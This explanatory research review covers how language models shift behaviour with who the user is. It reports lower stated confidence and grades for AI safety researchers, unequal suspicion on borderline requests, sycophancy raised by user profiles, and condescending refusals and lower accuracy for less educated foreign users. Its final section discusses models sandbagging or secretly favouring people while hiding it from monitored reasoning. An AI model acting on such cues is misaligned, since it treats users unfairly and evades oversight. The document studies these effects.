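# Context-Dependent Behaviour Shifts in Language Models and Their Persistence

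## What a context-dependent shift is and what could become of it

A context-dependent shift is a consistent change in a language model's behaviour caused by a feature of the context that should not affect the task, such as the user's identity. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same question asked twice can get different answers, and the shift usually appears only in averages over many trials.

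Suppose a model is handing out a fixed pool of food-bank vouchers to enrolled families when a starving person who is not enrolled asks for one. Two users, a fast-food worker with an ordinary Gmail address and a well-known AI researcher, put this dilemma to the model in identical words. The model must say whether it would give the voucher, and then how confident it is, in per cent, that it would act that way. Nothing about the vouchers depends on which user is asking. Yet over about a hundred such dilemmas per user, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 reported on average 1.4 percentage points less confidence to famous people in AI than to members of the general public.

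A percentage point is the unit for a difference between two percentages, so a fall from 80% to 78.6% is a fall of 1.4 percentage points. The experiment is a matched test: it gives a model the same tasks many times and changes only one feature of the context. If *y*ᵢ(A) is the model's score on task *i* with user A and *y*ᵢ(B) its score on the same task with user B, then over *n* tasks

shift = (1/*n*) Σ [*y*ᵢ(A) − *y*ᵢ(B)].

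Because the tasks are identical, their difficulty cancels out, and a difference too large for chance must come from the user.

Neither user would notice a shift of 1.4 points. The figure also concerns a self-report, meaning a model's description of itself rather than its behaviour. The shift's importance depends on what happens next. It could disappear with the next model, grow once models make decisions about money and health, or persist for years without affecting anything people care about.

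### What the context contains

A language model carries nothing from one conversation to the next except what training has fixed in its weights (the numbers that define it) and whatever a program puts back into its context, the text it processes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, divides the context into messages with roles. System messages come from OpenAI, and developer messages come from whoever built the application. People often call this opening material the system prompt. The conversation follows, with the user's messages, the model's replies, and the output of tools such as web search. The roles set an order of authority, and quoted documents and search results have no authority.

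Authority determines which sentences count as instructions, but a model computes each next word from everything in the context. A detail that nobody meant as an instruction can therefore still influence the answer.

Agent programs, which let a model read files and run commands for a user, add a lot of text to the context that the user never typed. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, put the e-mail address of the logged-in account in the context. The path of the working folder may also contain the user's name. Anthropic's documentation describes two kinds of memory: files named CLAUDE.md, which the user writes, and automatic notes, which Claude writes from the user's corrections and preferences. Both load at the start of every session, but the automatic notes load only up to their first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes.

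User awareness is a model's capacity to infer who is asking and to act on that inference. The model may be given the user's name, find it in a stored note, or work it out from the settings of a programmer's version-control software. User awareness is closely related to evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test and not in real use.

Some contexts contain no such label. An application may pass along only a question, and the model can then only infer from the writing who wrote it, or even whether there is an end user apart from the developer.

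### Recognising an author from a single text

A model can sometimes tell who wrote a text from the writing alone. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time and asked for the author's name. The models had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples for comparison. The team sent nearly all its queries through an API, which kept account details from reaching the model; in an early run, Claude Code had quoted the account holder's e-mail address while attributing a text the account holder had written. The 18,677 texts were either private or newer than the models' stated knowledge cutoffs, so a model could not simply recall a name printed beside the text.

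The largest set held 15,136 anonymous peer reviews by 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The organisers never published who wrote which review. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.5% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 48.8%, Gemini 4 Argon for 37.7% and GPT-6.1 Sol for 22.3%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open-weight model in the comparison, was right for 5.4%. Fable 5.2 did better on reviews from the *Nature* journals (78%) and worse on new papers about language technology (46%, counting any co-author as correct) and on Reddit comments (31%).

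Accuracy varied widely around these averages, depending on the person. Each model rated, from 0 to 3, how well it knew a given name. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. On Reddit, its accuracy ranged from 2% for accounts with no activity in the forum over the previous year to 69% for accounts with more than 500 posts. Accuracy was also higher for longer stories, at 13.8% for those under 500 words and 43.3% for those over 4,000, though each group had only about thirty stories.

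A model might identify authors this well just by knowing who works on what. To check, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only five topic keywords for each of 34 recent papers and asked it to name two researchers in the area. It named a real co-author for 12% of the papers, compared with 53% when given the title and abstract and 76% when given the full text. Topic therefore explains part of the recognition, but much of it depends on the text itself. Paraphrasing gives partial protection. When another model paraphrased the texts, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 16.8% to 10.4% on Reddit comments and from about 41% to about 15% on a smaller set of private reviews.

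The study's prompt asked models to name a person, which someone who wants help with a spreadsheet doesn't do. Its figures therefore don't measure how often a model recognises someone unprompted, or whether its answer then changes. Writing style reveals almost nothing about the identity of people who have published little, but a single remark can support a guess about someone's age, race or profession.

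### Wanted and unwanted adaptation

Many changes that depend on the user are improvements. Personalisation is a change in the answer that serves the particular user and that the user wants or would accept. For example, a user might say early on that analogies help and later get compound interest explained with one. *PrefDisco* (2025) formalises this idea by assuming that, out of a very large set Θ of attributes to which an answer could adapt, only a small subset *F*(*i*) matters for any task *i*. For an explanation of compound interest, the subset includes a liking for analogies but not the user's employer, so an answer that changes with the employer counts as a shift.

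Increased agreement with a mistaken user is a clear example of an unwanted shift. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to side with the user. They counted only inappropriate agreement, meaning endorsement of a claim or self-assessment that called for correction. They wrote 3,298 messages for 953 invented personas, labelled the validity of each claim in advance, and ran the messages on 14 models with and without a matching user profile directly before the question. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A long stretch of neutral analytical text in the same place lowered it slightly, so length alone does not explain the increase. Conversation from a different persona also raised it, so part of the effect seems to come from social context in general rather than the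 particular user's traits.

The messages were designed to draw agreement, so the rate in ordinary use may be quite different. The effect also depends on the kind of question. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports no systematic rise in sycophancy from personalisation on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style factual questions. Models gave way on those questions because the user challenged the answer, regardless of who the user was.

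Recommendations are harder to judge. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) gave popular chatbots 120,000 generated requests for advice on universities and neighbourhoods. When a student adds "I am Black", the chatbots tend to recommend more historically Black colleges, which may be what the student wanted. They also tend to do this, though to a lesser extent, when a student never mentions race but mentions volunteering with an organisation that mostly serves Black communities.

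The argument against this adaptation is that it gives people with the same request different results because of their race, in matters such as housing where discrimination has a long history. The model may also guess a user's race wrongly, since people of any race can play basketball or like Mexican food. But a model that ignores identity falls back on its defaults, and Kantharuban and colleagues found that these already fitted White users best. Everyone else had to disclose more to get an equally fitting answer. They recommend that models adapt only where the user wants it, and always reveal the influence of identity. The models they tested did not always reveal it. In GPT-4o's neighbourhood lists for Black users, the average Black share of residents was 12.5% when the request gave no sign of race, 15.9% when the model, asked afterwards, denied that race had played a part, and 35.6% when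 it acknowledged that race had. These models are old now and the figures may not carry over to newer ones, but the disagreement about whether models should adapt to race does not depend on them.

Company rules define the line only roughly. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec allowed personalisation based on a user's history to override only the lowest tier of defaults, such as those on style. A revision of October 29, 2026 added guidance on how models should use conversations and memories to understand what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This doesn't resolve the second student's case, because it is unclear what that student would accept. Researchers could find out by showing users both lists, explaining why they differ, and asking which they would keep.

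### Persistence, growth and harmlessness

A shift persists if it survives a change in the conditions under which researchers first found it. The most important changes are a new version of the model, a rewording of the task, longer use, and further training. To check for persistence, researchers repeat the matched test after the change and see whether the average difference keeps its sign and is still clearly different from zero. A shift can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, a shift that appears in many model versions but disappears when the question is reworded was probably caused by the original wording.

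Much further training is reinforcement learning, in which a model's attempts receive scores and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This can strengthen a shift that the scores happen to favour, even if nobody intended it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for 1,000 steps against grading instructions that stressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Inappropriate agreement ended 2.95 percentage points higher than under paired instructions that played those values down. The team had picked the values because they seemed likely to have this effect. Among values drawn at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

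How long a shift lasts also depends on whether anyone can detect it. Many current models write out their reasoning before the final answer, and developers can search it for signs of trouble. Verbalised awareness is user or evaluation awareness that a model states in this reasoning. If the reasoning shows no sign of a shift, people can find it only by running a matched test.

A shift grows when its size or consequences increase with the stakes, the model's autonomy or training. A setting is high-stakes if a changed answer can affect someone's health, money, legal position or safety, or the oversight of an AI system. Autonomy is how much the model does before a person checks its work. A shift's consequences can grow even when its size stays the same. For example, if a user profile increased inappropriate agreement by the same amount whatever the stakes, the extra agreement would do more harm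 when the subject is a drug dose. The consequences also grow with the number of cases. If a shift changes how often a model recommends "yes" by one percentage point and people follow the advice, it changes about two outcomes in 200 cases and about 10,000 in a million.

It is harder to show that a shift grows with the stakes than to show that it exists, because growth is a difference between two shifts. With equally large and independent samples at low and high stakes, the standard error of that difference is √2 (about 1.4) times the standard error of either shift alone. A test just large enough to detect a shift will usually be too small to tell whether it grows.

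A shift is harmless if its effect on decisions stays below a stated margin. Someone has to choose the margin before seeing the results, by judging how large an effect is acceptable for the model's intended use. Suppose a clinic will tolerate a difference of up to 2 percentage points in how often a model recommends an urgent appointment. A test that estimates the difference at 0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 1.4, supports calling the shift harmless for that purpose. A smaller test with the same estimate but an interval from −3 to 4 does not, because the interval includes differences larger than 2 points, although both results would be reported as "no significant effect". The margin also has to hold for the worst-affected group as well as for all users together, since a shift of +5 points for half the users and −5 for the other half averages zero.

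How long a shift lasts is therefore a separate question from how much it matters. A model family might use slightly longer sentences with professors for ten years without affecting any decision, while a shift in triage advice could do lasting damage in a single release of, say, six weeks. The 1.4 points in the voucher dilemmas fit neither description yet, because they measure stated confidence and nobody's voucher depended on it.

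## Matched tests with named users

The voucher dilemma comes from *User awareness in frontier models* (August 2026), the most detailed matched test so far of how models respond to particular people. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities, then repeated parts of the experiment on models from other companies.

### The users

The 280 identities form four groups of 70. The general-population group contains invented US residents with ordinary jobs and Gmail addresses. For the famous-AI group, the team hand-picked real people, with a deliberate tilt towards safety. Twenty-three are safety or alignment researchers, and the others include company founders, Turing Award winners, and ten venture capitalists and technology optimists for contrast. The famous-non-AI group contains actors, footballers, singers and other celebrities.

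The unknown-AI group separates the effect of a person's name from the effect of their employer. For example, the general-population group includes an invented student called Kyle Joffrion. The unknown-AI group includes the same name with an address at MIRI, the research institute founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI alignment. Yudkowsky is in the famous-AI group, also with a MIRI address. If Claude treats Joffrion at MIRI differently from Joffrion the student, the affiliation is responsible, and if it treats Yudkowsky differently from Joffrion at MIRI, the name is responsible.

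The team put each identity where Claude Code would normally keep it, in the account's e-mail address, the name of the working folder, and a memory file with the user's name and job or affiliation. The memory file pointed to a second file with more detail, but Claude never opened it. In a smaller version of the experiment, the team supplied only the e-mail address. Famous AI people had up to two addresses. The team constructed one from the person's employer and, for 59 of the 70, found another that the person had published. Figures for individuals average the results across their addresses.

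A famous name can have an effect of its own only if the model associates it with something. When the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 what it knew about the user, it recalled specific achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous users, though it sometimes added that the user might not be the same person. Recognition does not follow prestige closely. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) scored people by the share of 36 frontier models that could state a correct fact about them not given in the question. A credential that only a few hundred people receive each year led to recognition less reliably than a well-named side project did.

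### The tasks

For each identity, the model answered the same hundred or so items per task, once each. The team used Claude Sonnet 5 for three of the tasks and Sonnet 4.6 for grading.

The self-prediction task used dilemmas like the one about the food-bank vouchers. In another, the model has instructions to publish every verified customer complaint, but leaving one out would save a small family restaurant. Models sometimes misread the follow-up question about their confidence and gave the probability of the opposite action, so the team replaced every answer *x* with the larger of *x* and 100 − *x*, which means scores run from 50 to 100.

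For capability estimation, the model saw a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Without trying to solve it, the model estimated its chance of doing so.

In the grading task, the model had to score an exchange between a user and an assistant from 1 to 10. In the direct version, the prompt quoted the exchange and labelled it as output from Claude. In the prefilled version, the exchange appeared earlier in the same conversation, so the model seemed to be grading its own work.

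The last task used borderline requests, which sound potentially harmful but often have a safe and useful answer. GPT-5.5 judged each response without seeing who the user was. It recorded whether the response refused outright, whether it delivered what the user had asked for, and whether it showed suspicion of the user, for instance by questioning their motive. One of the researchers labelled 25 responses blind and agreed with these judgements in 92% to 96% of cases.

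### Group averages and individual people

With famous AI people, Claude's behavioural confidence was 1.4 percentage points lower than with the general population, its capability estimates were 1.5 points lower, and its direct grades were 0.11 lower on the ten-point scale. Claude also reasoned before answering more often for them, by 4.0 points on the self-prediction follow-up and 10 points on borderline requests. For unknown people with the same employers, the shifts were smaller but in the same direction. Fame outside AI seems to matter very little. In a repeat of the self-prediction task with reasoning switched off, celebrities differed from the general population by only 0.24 points, in the opposite direction.

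The shifts were strongly concentrated in a few people, which the averages don't show. Zhong and colleagues ranked all 280 identities by the average size of their shifts over five outcomes, after putting the outcomes on a common scale. Safety researchers held the top five places and eight of the top ten. They make up 23 of the 280 identities, so a ranking unrelated to occupation would put about one of them in the top ten. Claude's behaviour shifted most when the user was named as Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, or Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher. With Askell as the user, behavioural confidence fell by 5.0 points and the share of trials in which Claude used reasoning rose by 25 percentage points.

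These figures measure how a model responds to a name it learned from its training data. Zhong and colleagues stress that the results imply nothing about the conduct, views or trustworthiness of the people named. They found no evidence that any of these people sought different treatment.

### Why the five-point fall is not chance

An average over a hundred answers still contains noise, and ordinary users also differ a little from one another. To separate these sources, the team modelled each answer as a sum of four parts:

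*y*ᵤᵢ = *q*ᵢ + *g*ₖ + *p*ᵤ + *e*ᵤᵢ

Here *y*ᵤᵢ is the model's score for user *u* on question *i*. The question effect *q*ᵢ is how much that question raises or lowers everyone's score. The group effect *g*ₖ is the average shift for the user's group *k*, such as famous people in AI. The person effect *p*ᵤ is the lasting difference between this user and the rest of the group, with standard deviation σₖ within the group. The noise *e*ᵤᵢ is everything left over in a single answer.

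Averaging over *n* questions and subtracting the general-population average on the same questions removes *q*ᵢ, as in any matched test. What remains is the group effect, the person effect and the average noise. If a single answer has noise with standard deviation *s*, the average of *n* answers has noise of *s*/√*n*, and the person averages within a group spread out with variance

σₖ² + *s*²/*n*.

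For behavioural confidence, the noise in one person's average was 0.45 points. With about a hundred questions, this corresponds to noise of some 4.5 points in a single answer. The lasting differences among general-population users had a standard deviation of 0.44 points. Together they give

√(0.44² + 0.45²) ≈ 0.63 points.

A fall of 5.0 points is therefore 5.0 / 0.63 ≈ 7.9 standard deviations from the average ordinary user. The 0.63 is an estimate from 70 people, with a standard error of roughly 9%, but no plausible correction to it would make the result look like chance. The calculation is also slightly conservative, because Askell's figure averages two address conditions and is therefore less noisy than a figure from one condition.

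The same method shows why an average shift of only 1.4 points across a group can be convincing. Famous AI people vary much more than ordinary users do, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points including noise. Dividing by √70 gives a standard error of about 0.19 for their average. The smaller uncertainty in the general-population average raises this to about 0.21, so the shift is nearly seven standard errors from zero.

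The number of standard deviations measures how sure one can be that a shift exists, not how much the shift matters. If the team had asked ten thousand questions, there would have been much less noise and the same five-point fall would have been more than eleven standard deviations, but its consequences would have been the same.

The table gives Zhong and colleagues' estimates for each outcome. The estimates of the spread among famous AI people use the constructed addresses. Both spread columns exclude sampling noise.

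| Outcome | Average shift for famous AI people | Noise in one person's average | Spread among general-population users | Spread among famous AI people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural confidence (points) | −1.4 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 1.54 |
| Use of reasoning in self-prediction (points) | +4.0 | 3.45 | 3.94 | 6.98 |
| Capability estimate (points) | −1.5 | 1.20 | 0.34 | 1.14 |
| Direct grade (out of 10) | −0.11 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.083 |
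| Refusal (points) | close to zero | 2.65 | 1.83 | 2.52 |
| Suspicion (points) | varies by person | 2.77 | 1.04 | 3.71 |

The spread among famous people in AI is more than three times the spread among ordinary users for confidence, capability and suspicion, but only about 1.4 times for refusal.

A weakness of the model is that it treats the questions as fixed. Claude answered each question only once per user, so the noise term also includes any tendency to treat one user differently on one particular question. The small errors above show that the shift would probably reappear with other people of the same kind on the same hundred dilemmas, but they are weaker evidence that it would reappear on a different hundred.

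### Unequal treatment of borderline requests

Claude refused well-known people in AI outright about as often as anyone else, but the content and tone of its responses varied more. Claude was suspicious of one prominent figure 7.3 percentage points less often than of the average ordinary user, and provided the requested content 8.1 points more often. It was suspicious of another 14 points more often than of the average ordinary user, and provided the content 13 points less often. The requests were identical, so Claude treated at least one of these people worse than the request warranted.

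These figures are much noisier than the confidence scores because each response counts only as suspicious or not. The 7.3-point difference is larger than the five-point fall in confidence, but it is only about two and a half standard deviations from the average ordinary user, which is not very surprising among 280 people. The 14-point difference is much harder to explain by chance. The wide spread in suspicion among famous AI people is also good evidence that some of the variation is real, even where one person's figure is uncertain.

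Zhong and colleagues judged that none of the content Claude supplied appeared truly harmful. The disparity is still a fairness problem, because a researcher whom the model doesn't recognise may have to justify a legitimate question that it answers at once for someone else.

### Newer models and other companies

To see whether the shift depends on one version of Claude, the team gave the self-prediction and grading tasks to 24 models, covering successive versions of six families (DeepSeek, GLM, Gemini Flash, GPT, and Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus). The team used Askell's identity and two invented names instead of all 280 users. Each invented name appeared once with an Anthropic address and once with a Gmail address. A short system prompt identified the user, and the team ran 200 items per task for each identity.

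Askell's identity lowered behavioural confidence in 22 of the 24 models, direct grades in 21 and prefilled grades in 22, compared with the invented Gmail users. The drop remained statistically significant in 16, 13 and 12 models respectively after a correction for testing many models at once. No model showed a significant increase. The team had chosen Askell because Sonnet reacted strongly to the name, but that choice can't explain why scores also fell in models from other companies.

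The shifts neither grew nor shrank steadily from one version to the next. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, had a larger grading shift than Opus 4.8. This supports persistence across the versions tested, which run from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 5. The tests did not include later models such as Claude Fable 5.2.

Zhong and colleagues then repeated most of the study with all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Famous AI people again received less behavioural confidence, by 1.39 points with constructed addresses and 1.64 with published ones. With only the e-mail address in the context, the drops were 0.81 and 0.65 points. Grades fell by 0.05 to 0.08. GLM-5.2 always reasons in this set-up, so how often it reasoned could not change, but it reasoned at greater length for famous AI people on every task. Differences in suspicion between individuals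 were no longer significant.

AI safety identities again took eight of the first ten places, but the individuals changed. Yudkowsky had by far the largest overall shift, and Askell came 45th. Angel Diaz, an invented person with an address at Redwood Research, a safety organisation, came second, compared with 37th on Claude. No model can recognise an invented person from their work, so a high rank doesn't always require recognition. Diaz's rank must be due to the employer, the sound of the name or chance.

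The two runs used different models and different surrounding programs, so they don't show precisely how Claude and GLM differ. They do suggest that the kind of person who causes a shift varies less between runs than the particular person does. Testing GLM only with Askell's name would have missed most of the effect.

### Reworded questions and grading instructions

The fall in Claude's confidence also appeared with most other follow-up questions, so it isn't specific to the original request for a percentage. The team kept the same dilemmas and tried 20 other questions, such as how likely the model would be to reverse its answer if the user pushed back, how comfortable it had been answering, and how strongly it would prefer to leave the decision to a human. Counting the original question, answers to 15 of the 21 differed significantly between users, generally towards more hesitation and self-doubt.

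Grading was easier to influence. Describing the graded text as the work of GPT or "an AI model", or telling the grader to be objective, narrowed the gap between users but did not close it. The gap also persisted with the published grading instructions of MT-Bench and UltraFeedback, two widely used systems for scoring model answers, but closed with those of a third system, Prometheus. Other models had written four longer sets of criteria, and all but the longest closed the gap. More detailed criteria can evidently help, but their length alone does not reliably predict whether they will.

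### Switching reasoning off

Claude reasons more often for famous AI people, and longer reasoning might make it less confident. Zhong and colleagues tested this by switching reasoning off for the whole set of users. Without reasoning, the average fall for famous AI people was 1.07 points with constructed addresses and 1.26 with published ones, compared with 1.34 and 1.52 at a high reasoning setting, so 80% and 83% of the shift remained. For Askell, the fall with the constructed address was 5.02 points without reasoning and 5.49 with it, and the fall with the published address was 4.84 without reasoning and 4.53 with it.

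A plain job description had a different effect. The team took 32 unknown-AI identities and changed only the sentence about the user's work. Saying that the user tested Claude for misaligned behaviour lowered confidence by 3.82 points, more than a famous name did on average. Without reasoning, the drop was 1.70 points, or 45% of the drop with reasoning. Stated expertise therefore seems to work largely through the model's reasoning, while a recognised name seems to affect the answer more directly.

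The written reasoning is consistent with this. For some invented users with a stated job, Claude mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in 48% of responses and the user's identity in 25%. In the main experiment, where the context gave a name and affiliation, a judging model found verbalised evaluation awareness in 1.5% of 14,066 trials and verbalised user awareness in 0.84%. These trials came from the identities with the most extreme shifts, where such remarks should have been easiest to find.

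Remarks of this kind were too rare to have produced the shift in confidence. The judge flagged at most 7 of 100 transcripts for any combination of identity and task. Confidence scores run from 50 to 100, so even if all seven flagged answers had dropped by the full 50 points, the average would have fallen by 3.5 points, less than the 5.0-point drop for Askell. In the median combination, the judge flagged one transcript, which could lower the average by at most half a point.

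### Less mention of the user, same shifts

Across the 24 models, verbalised awareness mostly declined from older versions to newer ones. With Askell as the user, GLM-4.6 mentioned who the user was in 64% of its reasoning traces and a possible evaluation in 31%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 30% and 7.7%. Both rates were below 3% for the latest Claude and GPT models, and they also fell across GLM and DeepSeek versions. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, mentioning who the user was in 63% of traces.

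Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 verbalised awareness in fewer than 2% of traces but still gave significantly different answers depending on the user. Someone who monitored only these models' reasoning would wrongly conclude that the shifts in behaviour had gone away.

How far the awareness itself declined is somewhat uncertain. For several closed models, the companies provide only a summary of the reasoning, which can omit a passing remark about the user. The judge also made mistakes. In a hand-checked sample, about 73% of the traces it flagged for evaluation awareness showed it, compared with 94% for user awareness. Most of the errors came from grading tasks, where words such as "evaluate" are part of the task. These problems affect the exact rates more than the main point, that a shift can be present when the available reasoning gives no sign of it.

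### Evidence that the shifts are harmless

Several results suggest that little of importance changes. The average for refusal, the outcome closest to a decision, barely moved. In most of the other differences, the model gave somewhat lower scores throughout but still ranked the items in nearly the same order. After adjusting for each user's overall score level, Zhong and colleagues looked for items that the model ranked differently for famous AI people than for ordinary users. They found 13 of 100 in self-prediction, 4 of 99 in capability estimation and 1 of 100 in refusal.

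In grading, the order changed more, with 28 of 100 items moving in the direct version and 19 in the prefilled one. A fall of 0.11 in the average grade is equivalent to taking one point off every ninth answer. Whether these changes matter depends on how a developer uses the grades. A developer who uses them to choose the better of two answers would not be affected by a uniform fall, but might choose differently on the items whose order changed. A developer who accepts every answer above 7 would reject some that had previously passed.

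On some tasks in the small pilots before the main study, the user seemed to make no difference. One such task was judging whether a transcript contained reward hacking, meaning that a model had exploited a flaw in its scoring instead of doing the task. These tasks tended to have fairly objective answers, and Sonnet already scored close to the maximum on them. The result is encouraging because many practical tasks also have a right answer. But a model that gets almost everything right has little room to shift, so the pilots don't show whether having an objective answer prevents a shift or the tasks were merely too easy.

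The team ran the full study only on tasks that had shown a signal in the pilots, and chose the Claude models with some of the largest effects. This is a sensible way to study a small effect in detail, but the averages probably overstate how much a name changes the results of a randomly chosen task on a randomly chosen model.

### What a stated confidence is worth

The larger doubt is that the tasks on behavioural confidence and capability estimates measure self-reports, which are poor evidence of what a model does. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared how models, including Claude Sonnet 5, predicted they would behave with how they behaved on nine evaluations of tendencies such as giving in to pushback and lying under pressure. When models were given a description of the situation, their predictions of how often they would do something had an average correlation of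 0.04 with how often they did it, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Showing them the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24.

Even this modest success did not depend on the models' knowledge of themselves. When the same models answered about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. It was higher still, at 0.35, for the average of what other models said about themselves. Models also reported less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. Changing the user may similarly change how a model describes itself without changing its actions.

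Capability estimates have the same problem. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports quick experiments from December 2026 in which recent models underestimated their abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rated themselves about the same on an index of general capability, and models given web access and tools to test themselves barely changed their estimates. So a 1.5-point drop in such an estimate does not show that the model would solve fewer problems.

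Lower confidence isn't necessarily an improvement, even if models are too sure of themselves. The dilemmas are the same for every user, so if the model would act the same way for everyone, two different confidence figures can't both be right, and at least one user gets a worse estimate. If it would treat users differently, both figures might be accurate, and the shift would then extend to its actions. Blandfort and Pawar compared predictions across situations, not users, so their results don't show which is true. Researchers could test this directly by having the model hand out the vouchers under each user's name and counting who gets one.

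Grades and responses to borderline requests deserve more weight than the confidence figures, even though the group averages are small, because they are the model's actual work, as when a company uses it as a grader. However, these results come from short exchanges in which the answers had no consequences. In a long task, a model would have many more opportunities to adapt to the user, and the differences could accumulate or cancel out.

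### Evidence from other teams

No other team seems to have repeated the full design with named users. The *Research* page of Transluce, the nonprofit that published the study, listed no follow-up on user awareness as of early November 2026. The GLM-5.2 run is a useful replication, but the same researchers carried it out with the same questions and users.

The closest independent test involves famous people described in a text rather than famous people asking the questions. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) wrote short texts about ordinary people and gave the main character either the name of one of 995 public figures or a matched non-famous name. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna had to label the person's occupation, age, country and gender using only the text.

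When a text contradicted the models' knowledge of the famous person, all three followed the text. When the text omitted a detail, the correct label was that it was not stated, but GPT-5.6 Luna often answered from memory. It assigned the celebrity's real occupation 17.0 points more often than with an invented name, the real age bracket 14.9 points more often and the real country 6.8 points more often. The effect appeared only for figures the model recognised.

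Names also affected a judgement that resembles grading. Wang and Song asked models to rate job applicants' leadership from 1 to 10, using profiles that contained little beyond hobbies. A famous name raised the rating by 0.22 points in GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.28 in Gemini 3.8 Flash. These increases are at least twice the grading shift for famous AI users, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

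Both studies suggest that a name matters most when evidence is thin. When the text settles the answer or the task has a clear solution, the models mostly give that answer whoever is involved. A name can have more influence in a dilemma with two defensible choices. This pattern would limit the harm in tasks such as arithmetic, but many important judgements about people rest on incomplete information.

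Wang and Song also found that incentives in the prompt can increase the effect. A warning that annotators with low accuracy would lose their place on the project raised the rate of labels from memory by 8.7 points, and a promised bonus for specific labels raised it by 12.4. The incentives were only words, and the bonus openly rewarded guessing, so this is weak evidence about real stakes. It does show that the size of an effect measured under neutral instructions can change when the instructions do. A one-sentence reminder that the person might merely share a celebrity's name removed the effect, as did hiding the name, but both changes made some gender labels worse.

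### The worry about what comes next

Zhong and colleagues describe the current shifts as relatively benign but suggest that they may be precursors of something worse. A model might deliberately underperform when it recognises the person testing it, and so hide a dangerous ability. Or it might behave well towards almost everyone and manipulate a few powerful people. Either behaviour would require the model to infer who is present and act differently as a result, and would be harder to catch if the written reasoning gave no sign of it. The experiments show mild forms of the inference, the change in behaviour and the omission from the written reasoning.

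These results do not show that the shifts serve a purpose. Hesitating over a food voucher or marking an answer down by a tenth of a point has no obvious benefit for the model or anyone else. Claude estimated a lower chance of success when the user was a famous person in AI, which looks a little like underperformance, but nobody compared how many problems it solved for each user. Reduced suspicion of some people comes closer to favouritism. Zhong and colleagues call it a possible mild form of secret loyalty, in which a model advances someone's interests without saying so, but they think it very unlikely that companies trained models to favour particular researchers.

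A simpler explanation is that safety researchers' names appear in the training data beside careful discussion of how AI systems might fail, so seeing such a name makes the model write more cautiously. That would explain why celebrities outside AI have so little effect, why a job description that mentions alignment testing has a large one, and why models with different training data react most strongly to different people. It doesn't easily explain why the effect of a name depends so much less on reasoning than the effect of a job description does. Even if the shift starts as a harmless association, it could become harmful if later training rewards it.

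The worry matters for safety tests even if no model has any such purpose. Many of these tests use invented people and companies. Among 280 users, the largest shifts came mostly with the names of real safety researchers, so a test that uses only invented people could find almost no shift even if the model behaves differently with people it recognises.

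## Matched tests with demographic cues in consequential advice

Many people who ask a model for advice reveal their gender, education, income or nationality, on purpose or in passing. Researchers have tested whether such details change advice on pay, insurance, law and medicine, where a wrong answer can harm someone's finances or health. Some of the shifts were far larger than the one- or two-point drop in stated confidence produced by a famous name. Others were close to zero, sometimes for the same kind of question.

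### Exam questions after a short biography

Some of the largest shifts appeared in models that companies have since replaced. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small Llama 3 8B. They compared each model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions with and without a short first-person biography placed before the question. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. The questions came from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

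Claude 3 Opus answered 95.6% of the SciQ questions correctly when given no user biography. Its accuracy was 94.8% when the biography described a highly educated Iranian, 91.7% for a less educated American and 69.3% for a less educated Iranian. The two traits together lowered accuracy much more than either did alone. GPT-4 showed no significant difference in this comparison, although its SciQ accuracy fell by two to three points with another set of less educated users.

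Claude also declined almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions asked without a biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged about 44% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking, and some imitated broken English. For less educated users from Iran or Russia, Claude declined questions on topics such as nuclear power and female health that it answered correctly for other users.

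The results for Llama 3 suggest that the wording of a biography matters as well as the trait it describes. With a machine-written biography of a highly educated Iranian, the model's SciQ accuracy fell from 88.7% to 77.0%. With biographies adapted from those of real PhD students, the model scored between 89% and 90% for highly educated Iranians. On TruthfulQA, the biography of a less educated Iranian raised the model's accuracy from 44.1% to 50.1%. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledged in their 2024 preprint that machine-written biographies tend to caricature people, which may exaggerate the effects.

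### Questions that follow a real conversation

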